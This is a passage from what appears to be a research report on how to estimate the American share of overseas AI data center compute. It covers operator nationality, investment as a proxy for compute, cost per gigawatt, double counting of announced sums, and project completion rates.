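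The Johor campus is much harder to classify. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* lists 473 MW of IT power and about 584,000 H100e, but it gives the chip owner as unknown and lists no user. DayOne's filing gives some clues about the users. One customer provided almost 70% of the company's revenue in both 2025 and the first half of 2026, and Oracle provided about 15% in that half-year. DayOne describes the largest customer only as a global technology company with a leading short-video platform, but according to 智东西, the news site The Information identified it as ByteDance. ByteDance has committed to lease 838 MW at DayOne's sites in Malaysia, Thailand and Finland.

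These figures are company-wide, so they do not show who uses the Nusajaya campus. Oracle's involvement makes that even harder to tell. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball (2025) write in *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market* that Oracle's relationship with ByteDance set off Johor's rise as an AI hub. If ByteDance rents some of the chips through Oracle, those servers are in Malaysia, in a building run by a Singaporean company, and an American cloud provider rents them to a Chinese user. Under the rule for the 775 projects, the operator could be DayOne or Oracle. Oracle is the better answer for regulating the workload, because it could close ByteDance's account without shutting down the data hall.

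User nationality can also change faster than the other two. ByteDance's share of DayOne's contracted commitments falls below half in 2027, so the mix of users will shift while DayOne keeps running the same buildings. Estimates by user would need frequent updating and would depend on leaks, since neither DayOne nor Nscale named ByteDance in its filing.

Stargate UAE is a joint project of the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and Japan's SoftBank, according to The National's *How Stargate UAE outsizes the world's largest data centers* (2025). Data Center Map's *Stargate UAE* lists G42's data center company, Khazna, as the developer. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* lists OpenAI as the user and G42 as the likely chip owner, but adds that G42, Oracle or both may buy the chips under the reported export agreements. The site was still under construction in mid-November 2026.

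The operator is the least certain entry. An unsigned web list, *gigawatt site inventory*, names G42 as the builder and OpenAI and Oracle as the operators. This is plausible, since Oracle has a similar role for OpenAI in Abilene, but Khazna could still run the building. In that case, both an Emirati and an American company would qualify as the operator under the either/or rule.

Epoch AI projects that Stargate UAE will cost $37.9 billion when it reaches 1 GW of IT power, around the start of 2028. The project is too recent to be in the 775-project dataset, but adding it would raise the total to about $398 billion. The American share would rise from 48% to 53% if the operator were classified as American, and fall to 43% if it were classified as Emirati. Classifying this one project differently can therefore change the American share by almost ten percentage points, far more than most errors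 in the rest of the list.

### Headquarters and ultimate ownership

An operator's nationality can be unclear even when the operator is known. The Shanghai-based data center company GDS set up DayOne in Singapore in 2022 as GDS International, according to Reuters' *Data center operator DayOne considering dual IPO in Singapore and US*. DayOne took its current name when it separated from GDS in January 2025. GDS's stake fell from about 52.7% after a first funding round in 2024 to about 19.4% by late 2026. Two investment firms, Coatue from the United States and Hillhouse, which was founded in Beijing, now hold about 19.5% each.

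Press descriptions of DayOne's nationality differ. On June 5, 2026, DayOne (2026) called itself "Singapore-headquartered" in a press release about new funding. The same day, *DayOne Closes $4.5B Series C as GDS' Overseas Unit Eyes $20B IPO* (Cole, 2026) described it as the overseas unit of China's GDS. A researcher who takes nationality from news articles could record DayOne as either Singaporean or Chinese.

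Richardson and colleagues collected their data in mid-2024, when GDS still had a majority. If the researchers traced the company to its parent, as they did with Raxio, its sites would count as Chinese, but if they used the company's own headquarters, the sites would count as Singaporean. Someone repeating the search today would have less reason to classify the sites as Chinese, although the buildings and the largest customer are the same. Asia Tech Review's *DayOne* describes this change as a "Singapore flip" that other Chinese companies could easily copy. If they do, estimates based on headquarters will show Chinese companies operating less abroad, even where little has changed at the sites.

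The place of incorporation has a stronger basis in law. In the Barcelona Traction case of 1970, the International Court of Justice tied a company's nationality, for the purpose of diplomatic protection, to the country where it is incorporated and has its registered office. But this test fits data centers poorly. Maples Group served as DayOne's Cayman Islands counsel (*迈普思集团为 DayOne Data Centres Limited的 10亿美元 B轮融资提供法律咨询服务*, 2025), which suggests that DayOne is incorporated there. If so, the test would make the Johor campus a Cayman data center, which few people would call it. The test would also count many of Microsoft's and Amazon's foreign sites as local, because both companies own subsidiaries abroad, even though American law can reach data there through the parent company.

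Tracing each operator to its ultimate majority owner avoids both problems. Under this rule, Microsoft's subsidiaries and Raxio are American, and GDS International was Chinese in mid-2024. The rule gives no parent for today's DayOne, where no shareholder is close to a majority, or for an evenly split joint venture. Headquarters is a workable fallback in those cases. Recording both the headquarters and any majority parent would let readers see how many projects change country depending on which is used.

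Dividing a project's value among its shareholders would give a number for every case. Of the $17.9 billion that Epoch AI estimates for the Nusajaya campus, about $3.5 billion each would go to Coatue, Hillhouse and GDS, and about $7.4 billion to smaller investors. This would help track who profits from data centers, but it fits the legal question badly, because a 19.4% stake does not let the Chinese government order DayOne to shut down that share of the campus.

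## Why investment value stands in for compute

Once each project has an operator, the simplest way to estimate a country's share is to count its projects, but a count ignores how much they differ in size. In the 775-project dataset, the average investment is about $1.2 billion for an American-operated project and $0.3 billion for the rest. (Projects with no published sum count as zero in both averages.)

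AI compute is also concentrated in few data centers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that its database covers 46% of the AI compute operating worldwide in December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The database lists only 99 of the world's roughly 12,000 data centers. Counting sites is therefore a poor way to estimate who operates the compute.

Richardson and colleagues weighted projects by investment because too few operators publish their chip counts to weight them by compute directly. They suggest that future research test whether investment is a reasonable proxy.

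### Money, chips, power and floor area

| Measure | How often sources give it | How closely it tracks compute |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | For a minority of the 775 projects | Very closely, if the chip type is known |
| Power | For 35% of Data Center Map's listings; from the owner for 15% of the AI supercomputers in Pilz and colleagues' dataset | Closely among sites with similar chips, loosely otherwise |
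| Floor area | For 35% of Data Center Map's listings (space for servers) or 17% (whole building) | Loosely |
| Investment | Missing for many of the 775 projects; available for a limited subset of Pilz and colleagues' systems | Depends on prices and on what the sum pays for |

Chip counts would be the best measure, but companies often keep them private so that competitors can't tell how much compute they have. The numbers they publish can be vague. Pilz and colleagues quote Amazon describing clusters of "more than 4,000" Nvidia A100 chips, and the cloud company Vultr advertising "thousands" of AMD chips. A count is also of limited use without the chip type, because chips vary in power. Nvidia's H20, made for the Chinese market, has about one seventh of the H100's raw computing power.

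Power is a good substitute for a chip count when the chip type is known. Pilz and colleagues calculated systems' power needs from the type and number of their chips, and found a correlation of 0.97 with the figures the owners had reported. Analysts can also estimate the number of chips from the power. The companies behind Stargate UAE named the server model and said that the first phase would have 200 MW, but did not say how many servers it would have. According to The Times of Israel's *Stargate UAE AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026*, the analyst firm TrendForce estimated that each 72-chip server uses about 140 kilowatts, which gives about 1,400 servers and 100,000 chips.

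Power is a much less reliable measure of compute when data centers use different chips. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* describes a Chinese site that probably uses H20 chips and has about 32,000 H100e on 169 MW of IT power, or 190 H100e per megawatt. Stargate Abilene has about 1,240 per megawatt, more than six times as many.

Floor area is an even worse measure of compute, because power per square meter varies so much between data centers. The National (2025) called a China Telecom data center the world's biggest before Stargate UAE, but gave its capacity as only 150 MW. xAI's Colossus already needed about 300 MW in March 2025, so "biggest" presumably referred to floor area.

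Investment figures may not be easier to find than power figures. OpenAI and G42 announced a capacity of 1 GW for Stargate UAE but did not disclose a cost (IEEE ComSoc, *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE*, 2025). A researcher who relied on that announcement would have added one project to the count and nothing to the investment value, even though Epoch AI expects the site to cost $37.9 billion. Pilz and colleagues found reported costs mostly for public-sector systems, which suggests that governments publish budgets more readily than companies do. Richardson and colleagues write that the investment value of many projects was unknown, but they do not say how many. Counting the blank entries in the dataset would help in judging the method.

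Investment value has two advantages over power as a measure of compute. It applies to every kind of project in the dataset, including a national cloud with no single site or a campus still being planned. Power can't be estimated from satellite images until the cooling equipment is installed, and estimating it for hundreds of sites would take a long time.

Measuring by investment value also gives less weight to data centers without AI chips. A megawatt of ordinary servers usually costs less than a megawatt of AI servers, but both count the same when the measure is power. The China Telecom site cost $3 billion, or $20 million per megawatt, about half of Epoch AI's estimate for an AI data center. The lower cost is consistent with a building full of cheaper servers, although the published figure may also leave out some of the servers.

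### What a billion dollars buys

Epoch AI estimates that an AI data center costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. About two thirds of this, $26 billion, goes to the servers and network equipment that do the computing, and the other $12 billion goes to the building, land and utility works.

The rest of the spending is also tied to the chips. A site's power supply and cooling limit how many chips of a given type it can run, so an operator who wants twice as many needs roughly twice the electrical and cooling equipment. Epoch AI finds that the price of AI chips per watt has stayed almost flat. Newer chips cost more, but they also use more power. A given sum therefore buys roughly the same number of megawatts whenever an operator spends it.

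Epoch AI estimates the hardware cost by dividing the IT power by the power one Nvidia GB200 NVL72 system needs, then multiplying the number of systems by the price per system. It takes construction costs from an index for major US markets and adds 7–10% for liquid cooling. The model describes a typical 1 GW site owned by a large American cloud company and powered from the grid. None of the 775 projects is in the United States and most are far smaller, so the $38 billion figure is only a rough guide to what they cost.

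At that rate, $1 billion pays for 1/38 of a gigawatt, or 26.3 MW. Converting this into compute requires an assumption about the chips. At Stargate Abilene's 1,236 H100e per megawatt, the result is:

$1 billion → 26.3 MW → 26.3 × 1,236 ≈ 32,500 H100e

Each H100e then costs about $31,000, including its share of the building. Older chips provide much less compute per dollar. The first two buildings that Epoch AI tracks at DayOne's Nusajaya campus had about 34,000 H100e on 50 MW at the end of 2024, or 680 per megawatt. With those chips, $1 billion would buy about 17,900 H100e.

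Epoch AI has revised its cost estimate once, from the November 2025 figure of $44 billion per gigawatt, of which $30 billion was for hardware. The revision raises the power that $1 billion buys from 22.7 to 26.3 MW, but it doesn't affect any country's share because it changes the estimate for every operator by the same factor.

Investment value can support claims about relative shares of AI compute, but it can't show how much the 775 projects have. The conversion would turn the dataset's $360 billion into about 9.5 GW and 11.7 million H100e. Epoch AI's estimate for the whole world was about 15 million in late 2025, more than a year after the data collection ended, and most AI compute is in the United States. Much of the $360 billion must therefore have gone to something other than AI chips, or not have been spent yet.

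### When a share of value equals a share of compute

The investment-weighted share is a simple fraction:

s = (value of projects that US companies operate) / (value of all projects)

For the 775 projects, s is about $173 billion divided by $360 billion, or 0.48. To turn this into a share of compute, divide each group's value by what the group pays per unit of compute. Let V be a group's total value and p its average cost per H100e:

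US compute share = (V_US / p_US) / (V_US / p_US + V_other / p_other)

If the two groups have the same average cost, p cancels out and the compute share equals s. If their average costs differ, the compute share differs from s unless one group operates everything.

Richardson and colleagues make a stricter assumption, that investment is proportional to compute capacity, and write that their estimate ignores bulk discounts and differences in costs between countries. Strict proportionality would require every project to pay the same price per unit of compute, which is clearly false, but the share only requires the average prices to match.

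For example, suppose that American companies operate two $2 billion sites. One pays $20,000 per H100e and gets 100,000, while the other pays $40,000 and gets 50,000. Together they have 150,000 H100e for $4 billion, an average of about $26,700 each. If a French company operates a single $4 billion site and pays $26,700 per H100e, it also has 150,000. The American share is 50% by value and 50% by compute, even though no two sites paid the same price. (The relevant average is total dollars divided by total compute. The simple average of the two American prices, $30,000, would give the wrong answer.)

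Differences between projects therefore don't distort the estimate if they are unrelated to the operator's nationality. Bulk discounts probably are related to nationality, because the average American-operated project in the dataset is about four times as large as the others, and the largest American cloud companies buy chips for many projects at once. If buying more lowers the price, American companies get more compute for their money and s is too low.

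Averaging also works better with many projects of similar size than with a few very large ones. A single $38 billion campus would make up about a tenth of the dataset's value, so an unusual price at that site would noticeably change its group's average.

The condition can fail even when everyone pays the same prices if some investment figures are missing. A project with no published sum adds compute to its group but no recorded dollars, which lowers the group's recorded cost per H100e. Suppose published sums cover 90% of the compute that American companies operate and 60% of everyone else's. The others' recorded cost per H100e would be two thirds of the American one, and an American value share of 48% would correspond to a true compute share of 38%. Large American companies announce their foreign investments prominently, so an error in this direction is plausible, but nobody has measured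 it.

### Correcting for different costs

The effect of a cost difference depends only on the ratio between the two averages. Let q be the amount that other operators pay per unit of compute, divided by the amount that US companies pay. Substituting q into the formula above gives:

US compute share = sq / (sq + 1 − s)

By investment value, the ratio of American to other operators is 48 to 52. If the others pay twice as much as American operators for the same compute, the ratio by compute is 48 to 26, and the American share rises to 65%. If they pay half as much, the ratio is 48 to 104, and the American share falls to 32%.

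| What others pay relative to US companies (q) | US compute share, all projects (s = 48%) | US compute share, AI projects (s = 56%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32% | 39% |
| 0.75 | 41% | 49% |
| 1 | 48% | 56% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 66% |
| 2 | 65% | 72% |

If other operators pay 10% more than American companies for the same compute, the American share of compute across all projects rises by about 2.4 percentage points. American companies would operate a majority once the others paid about 8% more. The American majority in AI projects is less sensitive to cost differences, and would disappear only if the others paid less than about 79% of what American companies pay.

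Cheaper construction lowers q only modestly, because hardware makes up most of the cost. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* estimates that building a 400 MW data center costs about $2.4 billion in China and $4 billion in the United States, before hardware. A 40% saving on construction reduces Epoch AI's $38 billion to about $33 billion, which gives a q of 0.87 if the hardware costs the same. Even if every non-American operator in the dataset built that cheaply, the American share would fall only to about 45%. A 40% difference in the price of compute hardware would have about twice the effect.

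The average cost of compute for the "others" depends mainly on projects whose operators nobody has identified. These make up 36% of the total value, compared with 11% for domestic operators and 5% for Chinese ones. If only the Chinese companies paid twice as much per unit of compute as everyone else, the American share would rise from 48% to 49%. If only the unattributed projects did, it would rise to 59%. Evidence about the price of Chinese chips therefore has little effect on the 48% figure, though it may matter for estimates of China's own compute.

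### Five data centers counted three ways

Epoch AI's estimates for five operating sites in Asia show how much the measures can differ. Two of the sites, the DayOne campus at Nusajaya and the VNET campus at Ulanqab, appeared earlier as examples of how to assign a nationality. Epoch AI's *Oracle Batam* covers the third, an Indonesian site that counts as American here and that Oracle reportedly leases from DayOne. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes the fourth, a campus in Inner Mongolia that uses Huawei's own Ascend chips. The fifth is Alibaba's site at Zhangbei.

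| Site | Operator nationality | IT power | Estimated cost | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle Batam, Indonesia | American | 72 MW | $2.7 billion | 84,000 H100e |
| DayOne Nusajaya, Malaysia | Singaporean | 473 MW | $17.9 billion | 584,000 H100e |
| Huawei Horinger, China | Chinese | 170 MW | $6.4 billion | 81,000 H100e |
| Alibaba Zhangbei, China | Chinese | 169 MW | $6.4 billion | 32,000 H100e |
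| VNET Ulanqab, China | Chinese | 221 MW | $8.4 billion | 123,000 H100e |

Adding up the columns by nationality gives these shares:

| Operator nationality | Share of projects | Share of value | Share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 20% | 6% | 9% |
| Singaporean | 20% | 43% | 65% |
| Chinese | 60% | 51% | 26% |

For all three nationalities, the value share is closer to the compute share than the project share is. Counting projects assigns about 45 percentage points of the compute to the wrong group, and weighting by value reduces this to about 25. Most of the remaining error comes from the Chinese sites, which have much less compute for the same estimated cost. The correction formula accounts for this difference. In this example, operators other than Oracle pay about 1.5 times as much per H100e as Oracle does, and setting q = 1.5 raises the American share from 6% to 9%.

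Without the three Chinese sites, investment value matches compute almost exactly. Oracle's site makes up 13.1% of the combined value of Batam and Nusajaya and 12.6% of their compute, while a count of projects would give it half. Both sites mostly use recent Nvidia chips. The dataset of 775 projects is more like this pair in that Chinese sites make up only a small part of its recorded value, but it also includes ordinary data centers and clouds with few or no AI chips.

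Epoch AI estimates the costs in this example from power, using the same $38 billion per gigawatt for all chips and countries. The example therefore shows the effect of differences in compute per megawatt, but not of differences in price. If Alibaba got its H20 chips cheaply, for instance, the Zhangbei site would cost less than $6.4 billion, and the value share would be closer to the compute share. A real test of the proxy would need sites where both the actual spending and the chips are public. Pilz and colleagues had access to reported hardware costs for some systems, but they still give their own cost estimates a 90% confidence interval of about a factor of three in either direction.

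## What an announced sum includes and how much gets built

Weighting by investment works best when each reported sum pays for one data center and its chips. But many sums also cover other spending or leave out the chips, and some are for sites that are never built.

Microsoft published an unusually clear breakdown of the $15.2 billion investment it announced for the United Arab Emirates in 2025. *Microsoft commits $15.2B to accelerate UAE's AI future*, from Middle East AI News, adds the operating costs for the later years.

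| Component | 2023–2025 | 2026–2029 (planned) |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending on AI and cloud data centers | $4.6 billion | $5.5 billion |
| Local operating costs | $1.2 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Stake in the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 | $1.5 billion | none |
| Total | $7.3 billion | $7.9 billion |

Data centers receive $10.1 billion, or 66% of the announced total, so using the total would overstate data center investment by about 50%. G42 might spend the $1.5 billion on its own data centers, and a separate row for those would count that money twice. UNCTAD's *World Investment Report 2026* (2026), from the UN's trade and development agency, lists Microsoft's UAE project at $5.5 billion, which matches the capital spending planned for 2026–2029. Careful researchers could therefore record the investment as the full announced total, $10.1 billion, or $5.5 billion.

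Some announcements mention data centers, but most of the money is for something else. Latitude Media reported in April 2025 that ADQ, a UAE state investor, had announced a $25 billion partnership to build power generation for data centers, mostly in the United States. Saudi Arabia's Project Transcendence, worth up to $100 billion, covers startups as well as data centers. Richardson and colleagues excluded staff training, but its cost can be excluded only if a source reports it separately.

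### A decade of spending at one site

Published costs for Brazil's largest data center project, at the port of Pecém, range from about $10 billion to $40 billion. The Brazilian developer Omnia is building it for ByteDance, TikTok's owner. Magalhaes and Fucuchima, writing for Reuters, reported a cost of R$50 billion (about $10 billion). Omnia would pay R$12 billion of this for infrastructure, and the client would pay the rest for servers and other IT equipment.

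TikTok later announced more than R$200 billion, including R$108 billion for equipment up to 2035, according to Canal Solar's *TikTok confirms mega-investment of R$ 200 billion in data center in Ceará*. UNCTAD lists the project at $40.6 billion. The Next Web's *Omnia and Casa dos Ventos sign $2bn power deal* still puts the combined investment at about $9.8 billion.

The lower figure fits the cost of the first set of machines. The Next Web reports a capacity of 200 MW, which would cost $7.6 billion at Epoch AI's rate of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. The R$200 billion plan is about five times that, so it probably includes later phases, replacement servers or both.

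ByteDance is on the list of presumed operators for the 775 projects, so this site would probably count as Chinese. Adding it to the dataset would raise the Chinese share of value from 5% to about 8% if the site is valued at $10 billion, or to 14% if it is valued at $40 billion.

### Buildings without chips

Omnia's R$12 billion is only a quarter of the first plan's investment, because the tenant buys the servers. MSCI's *The data center boom* (2025) estimates that the 47 GW of data centers under construction worldwide will be worth $550 billion when finished, or about $12 billion per gigawatt. Epoch AI estimates the same amount for the building, land and utility works alone, so MSCI's figure probably leaves out the chips too.

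The Star put the typical cost of a 120 MW site in Indonesia at $1.2 billion. That is only $10 billion per gigawatt, so it probably excludes chips. Latitude Media gives an estimate of $10–35 billion for a planned 3 GW campus in South Korea. With chips, a campus of that size would cost about $114 billion at Epoch AI's rate of about $38 billion per gigawatt.

This can distort the American share, because the large American cloud companies buy their own chips and can include their cost in announced sums, while a local landlord announces only the cost of a building. If American sums always included the chips, but half of the compute that others operate were in buildings announced without them, a 48% share of value would correspond to about 38% of compute. This is the same error as in the earlier example of missing sums. American landlords such as Equinix would reduce it, since their sums also leave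 out their tenants' chips.

### Counting the same money twice

A site's developer, its cloud provider and the AI company that will use it may each announce a sum for it. These sums should be added only if they cover different spending. Omnia's R$12 billion and its client's R$38 billion are separate parts of one budget, so adding them gives the correct total. TikTok's R$200 billion presumably includes the client's R$38 billion, so adding it as well would count the same servers twice.

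Omnia also signed a 20-year, $2 billion wind power contract for the site, according to Reuters' *Brazil's Omnia, Casa dos Ventos sign $2 billion energy deal* (2026). Someone who mistook the original plan, TikTok's plan and the power contract for three projects would record about $52 billion, and might assign the original plan to a Brazilian operator and TikTok's to a Chinese one.

Joint investments can also be double-counted. Kuehn and Chawla describe one of more than $5 billion by Amazon's cloud business and the Saudi company HUMAIN. If each company later announced the project separately, the full sum could appear once as American and once as Saudi.

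National pledges can cause double counting over several years. The EU's InvestAI initiative of February 2025 aims to mobilize €200 billion, including €20 billion for very large AI data centers that it calls gigafactories. A researcher who records the pledge and then adds each gigafactory when a company or government announces it will count the €20 billion twice. The other €180 billion is for AI investment in general and may never pay for a data center. A broad pledge also has no single operator, so recording it adds to the unattributed value and lowers the American share.

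Country totals overlap with individual projects in the same way. Real Asset Insight's *UNCTAD* (2026) reports $69 billion of data center investment in France in 2025, including $43 billion for one campus by the UAE fund MGX. Adding the two figures would count the campus twice and give $112 billion. The $43 billion is uncertain, since Latitude Media had reported a range of €30–50 billion for a French campus backed by MGX.

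### Projects with no published sum

A project without a published sum doesn't count toward the investment-weighted share. Suppose ten data centers cost $1 billion each, and American companies operate four of them and local companies six. The true American share is 40%. If only three sites in each group have a published cost, the dataset includes $3 billion for each group, and the estimated American share is 50%.

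The published results for the 775 projects suggest that missing sums are a real problem. Operators from outside the United States, China and the host country run 12% of the projects, or about 93. Their share of the value rounds to zero, so these projects total less than $1.8 billion, an average of less than $20 million each. At Epoch AI's rate for construction alone, $20 million pays for less than 2 MW. Some of these projects may be that small, but many probably have no recorded sum.

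Projects with domestic operators average about $0.5 billion. If the 93 projects averaged the same, they would add about $47 billion to the dataset and lower the American share from 48% to 42%.

Replacing missing sums with an average only works if projects without a sum resemble the others, and some evidence suggests they don't. *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (Miklian, 2026) found that American projects with no reported capacity were about 15 percentage points less likely to have started construction than others announced in the same month. If missing costs follow the same pattern, some projects without a sum will never have any compute, and assigning them an average would overcorrect.

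### Setbacks among the 775 projects

Richardson and colleagues found reports of setbacks for 12% of the projects. They counted any report of a major barrier, such as a delay, a cancellation or difficulty finding customers. The most common causes were political or regulatory problems in the host country and shortages of money, energy, skilled workers or chips.

Russia had the highest share of projects with reported setbacks, at 36%, followed by Malaysia and Pakistan at 30%, Ireland at 27%, and France and the Netherlands at 25%. Dutch projects consistently ran into environmental rules, while Russian ones had many kinds of problems. The comparison includes only countries with more than ten projects and at least three reports of setbacks, so a percentage can be based on very few projects. Russia's 36% could be four projects out of 11, and one more setback would raise it to 45%.

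The countries with the most setbacks were not the poorest or the most corrupt, but Richardson and colleagues caution that companies may avoid building in countries with unstable power grids or high corruption in the first place.

The 12% counts delayed and cancelled projects alike, so it is not a failure rate. It probably understates how many projects will eventually be delayed or cancelled, because some had only just been announced when data collection ended in 2024, and a small project can fail without any press coverage. Richardson and colleagues don't say whether they removed cancelled projects from the $360 billion total, which combines past and planned spending.

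### How much announced capacity gets built

The most detailed recent count, by Miklian, covers only the United States and includes 898 projects with a known county and announcement month. By October 2026, 43% had started construction, 46% were still only announced and 11% had been cancelled. Many of the announced projects are recent and may still go ahead. Miklian found no clear link between reported capacity and whether construction had started, so the results don't seem to depend heavily on small sites.

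Worldwide figures come mainly from the research firm Sightline Climate. In February 2026 it counted 140 projects due to open that year, with at least 16 GW of capacity. According to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), 5 GW of that capacity was under construction and up to 11 GW showed no sign of construction, although building usually takes 12 to 18 months. Latitude Media reports that a quarter of the projects had not disclosed their power source.

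*Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports that Sightline expected 30–50% of the projects to be delayed. Of 110 projects due in 2025, 26% were late. Cancellation was much rarer, with nine cases in Sightline's database at the time.

In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) argue that lists based on announcements contain too many speculative projects from inexperienced developers, who were never likely to meet their dates. One developer announced a 5 GW campus, with 300 MW due to open in 2026, but satellite images show no progress.

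SemiAnalysis's own forecast of North American capacity at the end of 2026 changed little over six months, by only about 1% for sites that large cloud companies build themselves and by less than 5% for sites that landlords build. SemiAnalysis sells a competing dataset, so it has an interest in the dispute. Its criticism is still convincing, and it also applies to the 775 projects.

Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* cites a Financial Times report that the satellite analytics firm SynMax found a risk of delay at about 40% of American AI data center sites due in 2026. The companies denied that they were behind schedule.

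Cancellations have become more common in the United States. McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, reports that community opposition stopped 16 projects in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier. The research firm Relae valued the 16 projects at $64 billion. Another firm, Data Center Watch, counted at least 75 projects worth more than $130 billion in the first quarter alone, but that count includes delays (Fortune, 2026). Both dollar totals may also be inflated in the same ways as other announced sums.

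The International Energy Agency also expects some announced projects to fail. But satellite tracking in its *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* shows that the capacity of specialized AI data centers more than tripled in 18 months. Many announced projects can fail even while construction is rapid, because developers propose far more than they can build. According to IET, 140 proposed schemes in the United Kingdom could need 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's peak demand.

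Even the amount under construction is uncertain. *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed* (Arnold, 2026) puts IT capacity under construction worldwide at 23 GW at the end of September 2025, about half of MSCI's 47 GW two months later. Including cooling and other overheads could raise the 23 GW to about 35 GW at most, so the two figures probably also use different definitions of construction.

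Failed projects don't change the American share if American and other operators complete the same proportion, by value, of what they announce. If American companies completed 80% and the others 60%, the American share would rise from 48% to 55%. If the rates were reversed, it would fall to 41%. Knuhtsen and colleagues think that large, experienced operators are better at getting sites built, which would favor American companies. However, Latitude Media reported in April 2025 that Microsoft had cancelled or delayed plans in several countries, including Australia and Indonesia. Nobody appears to have published completion rates by operator nationality.

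### Recording status, phases and money

A careful coder would record each project's status and the date of every change. Global Energy Monitor (2026) does something similar for gas and oil power plants, which it classifies as announced, pre-construction, construction, operating, shelved, cancelled, mothballed or retired. It tracks individual units as well as whole plants, an approach that would also suit a data center campus that opens one building at a time. Epoch AI uses satellite images, permits and company disclosures to date construction and power milestones at large American data centers.

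Announced projects need a further test to separate serious plans from publicity. Knuhtsen and colleagues look for at least two of secured land, a defined power source and approved permits. Data centers labeled "operating" also need checking, since many new ones in China reportedly stood empty in early 2025.

The money needs separate entries for what it buys, who pays and whether they have spent it. A record for Pecém might look like this:

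| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Status in May 2026 | Under construction |
| First phase due | 2027 |
| Capacity | 200 MW |
| Building and infrastructure | R$12 billion, paid by Omnia |
| IT equipment | R$38 billion, paid by the client |
| Spent so far | Blank until a company reports it |
| Long-term plan, not added to the total | More than R$200 billion, including R$108 billion for equipment up to 2035 |
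| Left out | $2 billion electricity contract |

With such records, researchers could calculate the American share separately for operating and planned sites. The 775 projects would be a good place to start, because they all date from 2024 or earlier and most have probably opened or visibly stalled by now.

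## Where equal money buys unequal compute

A billion dollars spent entirely on data centers can buy very different amounts of compute. The amount depends on when operators buy the chips, what the site is for, how large a discount they get, who makes the chips and where the site is located.

Each difference affects the American share of compute through q, the ratio of what other operators pay per unit of compute to what American operators pay. If q is above 1, that share is higher than the 48% American share of investment value.

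### When operators buy the chips

The performance per dollar of AI chips has improved by 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. Epoch AI calculates performance per dollar by dividing the total performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by the money spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars.

Performance per dollar improved by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, and then faster as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more performance per dollar on average than chips bought in 2024.

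That series starts too late for the 775 projects, which mostly date from 2020 to 2024. An older study by Epoch AI found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.07 years for the GPUs typically used in machine learning research and every 2.95 years for the top GPUs. Over four years, those rates give 3.8-fold and 2.6-fold increases. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year while their hardware cost grew 1.9-fold, so performance per dollar rose about 32% a year, or threefold over four years. A dollar spent on AI chips in 2024 therefore bought roughly three times as much compute as one spent in 2020.

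Money spent on buildings has also bought more compute over time. A building's cost depends mostly on how much power and cooling it can provide, and Pilz and colleagues found that AI supercomputers delivered 34% more performance per watt each year. Rising construction costs cancel part of this gain. *Data centre construction cost trends*, by the construction consultancy Turner & Townsend, reports that the cost per watt of a conventional data center rose 9.0% in its 2024 index and 5.5% in 2025.

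If American operators spent their average dollar one year later than the others, q would be about 1.32 and the American share of compute would be 55%, compared with 41% if they spent it one year earlier. The public dataset includes each project's announcement year, so it would be easy to calculate the average year for each group, weighted by value.

The announcement year is only a rough guide, though, because operators often buy the chips later. An operator that announced a project in 2024 and bought the chips in 2025 benefited from the 91% improvement, so a delay can increase the compute a fixed budget buys. The chip generation matters too. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's A100, which became common in 2021, gave about 70% as much performance per dollar as an H100 bought in late 2024. Most of the threefold gain since 2020 presumably came from replacing the older V100.

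### Data centers with few AI chips

A data center built for ordinary cloud services can cost nearly as much to construct as one built for AI. Turner & Townsend compared American data centers of similar IT capacity and found that liquid-cooled ones, the kind AI hardware needs, cost 7–10% more to build than air-cooled ones. In the liquid-cooled buildings, cooling and other mechanical systems take up more of the construction budget (33% versus 22%) and the building shell takes up less.

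AI sites can also save money on backup systems because some AI work can be interrupted, whereas a cloud provider has to keep its customers' services running.

Data centers differ mainly in the equipment operators put inside them. In Epoch AI's cost model, the building costs about $12 million per megawatt, and servers and network equipment for AI add $26 million per megawatt. An ordinary cloud site has cheaper servers and few or no AI chips, so it increases its operator's share of investment but adds little to that operator's share of AI compute.

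The dataset's AI label gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If all AI chips were in AI-labeled projects and everyone paid the same for them, the American share of AI compute would equal the American share of AI-labeled value, which is 56%. That corresponds to a q of 1.38 for the whole dataset. But some unlabeled cloud projects have AI chips and some labeled projects have few, so adjusting for this difference alone would probably put the American share between 48% and 56%.

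A single campus can contain both AI and non-AI buildings. Huawei started clearing land for three zones at its Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia in October 2023. According to Epoch AI, two of them later had enough cooling capacity to suggest AI work, and the third did not. An announced sum for the whole campus would include the third zone as well.

### Discounts for large buyers

Buyers negotiate chip prices privately, so there is little evidence on discounts. Pilz and colleagues assume a 15% discount for every system in their dataset, but they expect actual discounts to vary a lot between buyers. They cite figures from Citi analysts implying that Microsoft paid 33% less than other customers, and a report implying that Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States got close to 50% off the GPUs for its Summit supercomputer.

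Suppose every American operator gets Microsoft's discount and no other operator gets a discount. If the discount covers all the computing hardware, which is about two thirds of an AI site's cost, American operators pay 23% less for the whole site. The ratio q is then 1.29, and the American share rises to 54%. If it covers only the chips, which make up about half the hardware cost in Pilz and colleagues' formula, the share rises to 51%.

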